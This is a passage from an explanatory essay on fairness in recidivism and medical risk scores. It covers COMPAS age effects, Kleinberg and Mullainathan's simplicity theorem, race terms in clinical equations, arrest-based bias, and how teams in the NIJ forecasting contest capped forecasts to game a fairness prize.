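Both sets of figures can be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for the Black defendants and 39% for the white defendants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group (its sensitivity), and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend (its positive predictive value). In the first group it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 other people, so its false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In the second it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 other people, so the rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no useful score, whether it comes from a five-line card or a neural network, can equalise sensitivity, positive predictive value and false positive rate at once unless it predicts perfectly.

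ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants scored higher even after it adjusted for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this analysis went wrong because COMPAS is secret. ProPublica did not know how COMPAS uses age, so it had to assume a form for the effect, and it grouped defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a different formula, in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested that formula by plotting scores against age. People with no criminal record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. That edge was curved, although the formula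 implies a straight line. By their estimate, a year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

Neither the guide's formula nor ProPublica's bands match such a curve. The middle band groups 26-year-old defendants with 44-year-olds. Black defendants in these data had a median age of 27, against 33 for white defendants, so a regression with broad age bands can attribute part of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the COMPAS scores and checked whether race helped to predict what remained. Including race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%, and they suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

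Their conclusion is also tentative. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may be closely related to race, and adding race slightly improved the predictions with all four methods they tried. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to critics, quotes Northpointe's answer that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and not a technical description. Four years after ProPublica's article, researchers were still arguing about how COMPAS uses age, which anyone could look up if the score were a published point card.

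Publication would not have settled the argument about false positives. In the 2018 draft of their article, Rudin, Wang and Coker test a rule that predicts an arrest if the defendant is 24 or younger. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because more of the Black defendants are young. In the abstract, they call a model based on age as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the COMPAS gap is about 21 points in ProPublica's figures. Anyone can see exactly what the age rule does, but people may still disagree about whether a court should count someone's youth against them.

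### Limiting the gap between groups

A builder can write a fairness limit into the search for a card. SLIM already accepted a cap on false positives in the sleep apnoea study, and Langlade and colleagues adapted it to find the fairest and least fair cards among those that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The program first finds the lowest error rate any card can achieve on the data. It then solves a second problem:

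minimise (share of group 1 flagged − share of group 2 flagged)

subject to a maximum number of non-zero weights and a maximum error rate. Maximising the same difference gives the other end of the range. The program can prove that no permitted card lies outside it.

One study used ProPublica's Broward County data, with 27 yes/no facts about each defendant, to look for the fairest point score that was still nearly as accurate as the best one. A score could lose at most a fifth of the best score's advantage over predicting the most common outcome for everyone. For example, if the best score were wrong for 30% of people and the constant prediction for 45%, a permitted score could be wrong for at most 33%. Among permitted scores with five non-zero weights, even the one with the smallest racial gap flagged Black defendants more often than everyone else, by 18.7 percentage points on average.

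Part of that gap comes from how it is measured. Even a perfect predictor would flag Black defendants more often, by about 12 percentage points, because more of them reoffended in these data. On American census data, Langlade and colleagues found that every permitted card with fewer than 20 weights predicted a high income more often for men than for women. But among people who did earn a high income, a card could predict it more often for women.

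Longer cards gave the builder more choice over the gap between women and men. On the credit-card data, with a stricter accuracy limit, cards with nine weights predicted default more often for women than for men, by 0.9 to 12.4 percentage points. With fifteen weights, the gap ranged from 21.5 points higher for women to 12.0 points higher for men. These figures are averages over five samples of only 500 people, and the 0.9 had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so they are weak evidence that a nine-weight card has to disadvantage women. They do suggest that a builder who wants a very short card may have fewer ways to reduce a gap.

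Two point scores can differ in fairness. Wang and colleagues examined predictions of reoffending within two years in Kentucky, checking calibration and a form of AUC by race and sex. RiskSLIM's point score roughly met both standards for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The Public Safety Assessment, also a short published score, was poorly calibrated at its higher totals.

The way judges use a point score can undo whatever fairness it has. Wang and colleagues describe Megan Stevenson's finding that the gap in pretrial release between white and Black defendants seemed to widen after Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in different counties applied the score differently, and across the state releases rose more for white defendants.

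### How merging people can harm a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity itself makes rules less fair. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group.

Their rules choose people for a limited number of places, such as jobs or college admissions. A rule sorts people into cells, gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average and fills the places from the highest cell down. Accuracy here means the average outcome of the people chosen, and equity means the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. The proof assumes that:

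- group membership makes no difference between two people who are alike in every other relevant fact;
- the disadvantaged group is scarcer at every step up, so that of any two kinds of people, the kind with better prospects has more advantaged members for each disadvantaged one;
- different sets of people do not have the same average by coincidence;
- the simple rule defines each cell by fixing some facts and ignoring the rest, and at least one cell mixes people with different prospects.

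In this invented example, 1,000 prisoners apply for early release. Half belong to an advantaged group, A, and half to a disadvantaged group, D.

| Facts about the prisoner | Chance of staying out of trouble | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few convictions, completed training | 90% | 200 | 50 |
| Few convictions, no training | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| Many convictions, completed training | 40% | 90 | 120 |
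| Many convictions, no training | 20% | 60 | 230 |

A card that counts only convictions merges the first two rows into one cell of 500 people and gives them all a 75% chance, including the 50 members of group D in the top row, whose actual chance is 90%. If there are 250 places and the board chooses at random within the cell, only about 25 of those 50 are released.

The improved rule puts those 50 people in a separate group and releases them first. The table compares it with the original card and two other rules when there are 250 places.

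| Rule | Stay out of trouble | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions only | 75% | 30% |
| Convictions only, but the 50 go first | 77% | 38% |
| Convictions and training for everyone | 90% | 20% |
| Convictions and group membership | 77% | 0% |

The second rule beats the first on both counts, and it is never worse at any other number of places. But it releases 50 members of group D ahead of 200 members of group A with the same record. If the groups are races, a parole board probably could not do that lawfully. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may instead reflect something like geography or past schooling, which many institutions take into account.

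The third rule treats everyone with the same record alike. It is far more accurate than the original card but releases fewer people from group D. An agency that cannot use group membership may therefore have to choose between accuracy and equity, even though the theorem shows that both can be improved.

The last row illustrates their second theorem. Among people with few convictions, 77% of group A and 70% of group D stay out of trouble, because more of group A completed the training. A board that cares only about accuracy and cannot see the training records therefore has a reason to prefer group A, which it would not have if it could see both convictions and training.

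A more general version of the first theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people with different prospects. That includes point scores, but also a neural network that never receives the training records. In this example the problem comes from the missing input, which a second line on the card would supply.

The second assumption is also demanding. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which group A has slightly better prospects on average, 0.182 against 0.174, but group D has more members in the best category. In that example, one simple rule cannot be made both more efficient and more equitable, and adding group membership to a group-blind rule helps group D.

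Results on real data are less uniform than the theorem implies. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that more complex models generally had smaller accuracy gaps between groups in data on law students, incomes and local crime, though in a couple of cases the extra complexity made no significant difference. A review, *SoK* (2023), describes the trade-off between fairness and interpretability as complex and dependent on the data.

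### Race terms in medicine

Medical formulas have used race as a stand-in for facts they did not contain, much as the second theorem predicts. In 2007 William Grobman and colleagues published a calculator for the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally next time. It was a regression that added up weighted factors such as age, body mass index and earlier vaginal births, and subtracted from the total if the woman was Black or Hispanic. For a 30-year-old woman with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and a caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the calculator gave a 75% chance if she was white and 60% if she was Black.

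Darshali Vyas and other critics argued that the lower figure could steer Black and Hispanic women towards another operation. They also pointed out that the calculator included race but left out marital status and type of insurance, although both had predicted success in the original research. In 2021 Grobman's team published a version that removed race and ethnicity and added treatment for long-term high blood pressure. Its AUC was about 0.75, much the same as before, so removing race barely reduced overall accuracy.

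The change to the kidney equation was more complicated. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. This raised an estimate of 18 to 21, and American patients generally start to build up time on the transplant waiting list only at 20 or below.

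In 2021 an American task force recommended replacing the equation for kidney function with one that does not use race. According to Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. Removing race reversed the error for Black patients, to an underestimate of 3.6, and increased the overestimate for others to 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups without using race. In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old equation.

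Doctors and patients could argue about the race terms in both formulas because they were published. But the terms stayed in use for more than a decade, so publishing a term does not guarantee that it will be corrected quickly.

### Prior arrests

A score can also reproduce racial inequality without using race as an input. Suppose two 30-year-old men each commit ten minor drug offences, but police arrest the first once and the second five times because they patrol the second man's neighbourhood more heavily. The RiskSLIM rearrest card from the seventh section gives the first man 0 points and a 27% risk of arrest, and the second man 2 points and a 73% risk. If the heavily patrolled neighbourhood is mostly Black and the other mostly white, the card will rate Black residents as riskier for the same behaviour.

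Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect this. As long as the patrols continue, the second man is more likely to be arrested again, so 73% could be a well-calibrated forecast of arrest, but it would be a poor guide to which man is more likely to commit a crime. A black-box model trained on the same arrests would have the same fault.

A defence lawyer can see the card's line for five or more arrests and question it. But the points do not show how much of a man's record comes from his own conduct and how much from police patrols. Working that out would take other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about their own offending. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticises computer scientists for testing fairness methods on criminal-justice data, especially ProPublica's, without accounting for such complications. The criticism applies to the 18.7-point result above, which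 treats the recorded outcomes as the truth.

Wang and colleagues quote critics who want to abolish risk scores for this reason. They answer that bail and sentencing guidelines also use criminal history, so the bias would remain without the scores. Rudin and colleagues consider convictions a better measure than arrests, but a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so uneven policing affects both. Dropping criminal history would remove one of the two best predictors of reoffending, and the other, age, also differs by race in Broward County.

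### A fairness prize that rewarded flagging nobody

The Georgia forecasting contest, whose accuracy results the seventh section covers, also offered prizes for fairness. White and colleagues give the formula:

prize score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates between Black and white parolees)

*NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022) describes how the team eliminated the gap in false positive rates. A forecast counted as positive if it was 50% or more, so the team lowered every such forecast to 49.99% for women in all three years and for men in the third. This left no positive forecasts in those cases, and therefore no false positives in either group.

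They also tried the method on held-out data from the contest, with both a linear regression and the tree-based program XGBoost.

| Model | Brier score | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Prize score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.793 |
| Linear regression, capped | 0.192 | 0% | 0% | 0.808 |
| XGBoost | 0.192 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.796 |
| XGBoost, capped | 0.193 | 0% | 0% | 0.807 |

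The cap hardly affected the Brier score, because few people had a forecast above 50% and the penalty for a modest error is small. Lowering a correct forecast of 60% to 50%, for example, adds only 0.01 to that person's expected score. But the capped models had a sensitivity of zero, so a parole officer who relied on their flags would have missed everyone who was later arrested. With the cap, the simple and complex models could satisfy the measure equally well without treating any parolee more fairly.

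Wheeler reports in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that his prize-winning team used the same trick, with a logistic regression in two rounds and XGBoost in the other. He says a 50% threshold makes no sense in practice, and would prefer a formula that adds a penalty for the gap, with an adjustable weight. Porter and Mohler recommend reporting false positives and missed cases at several thresholds. The contest could also have required every entry to flag the same share of parolees, such as the riskiest fifth. Entrants would then have gained nothing by capping their forecasts, and the judges could have compared each model's mistakes for Black and white parolees.
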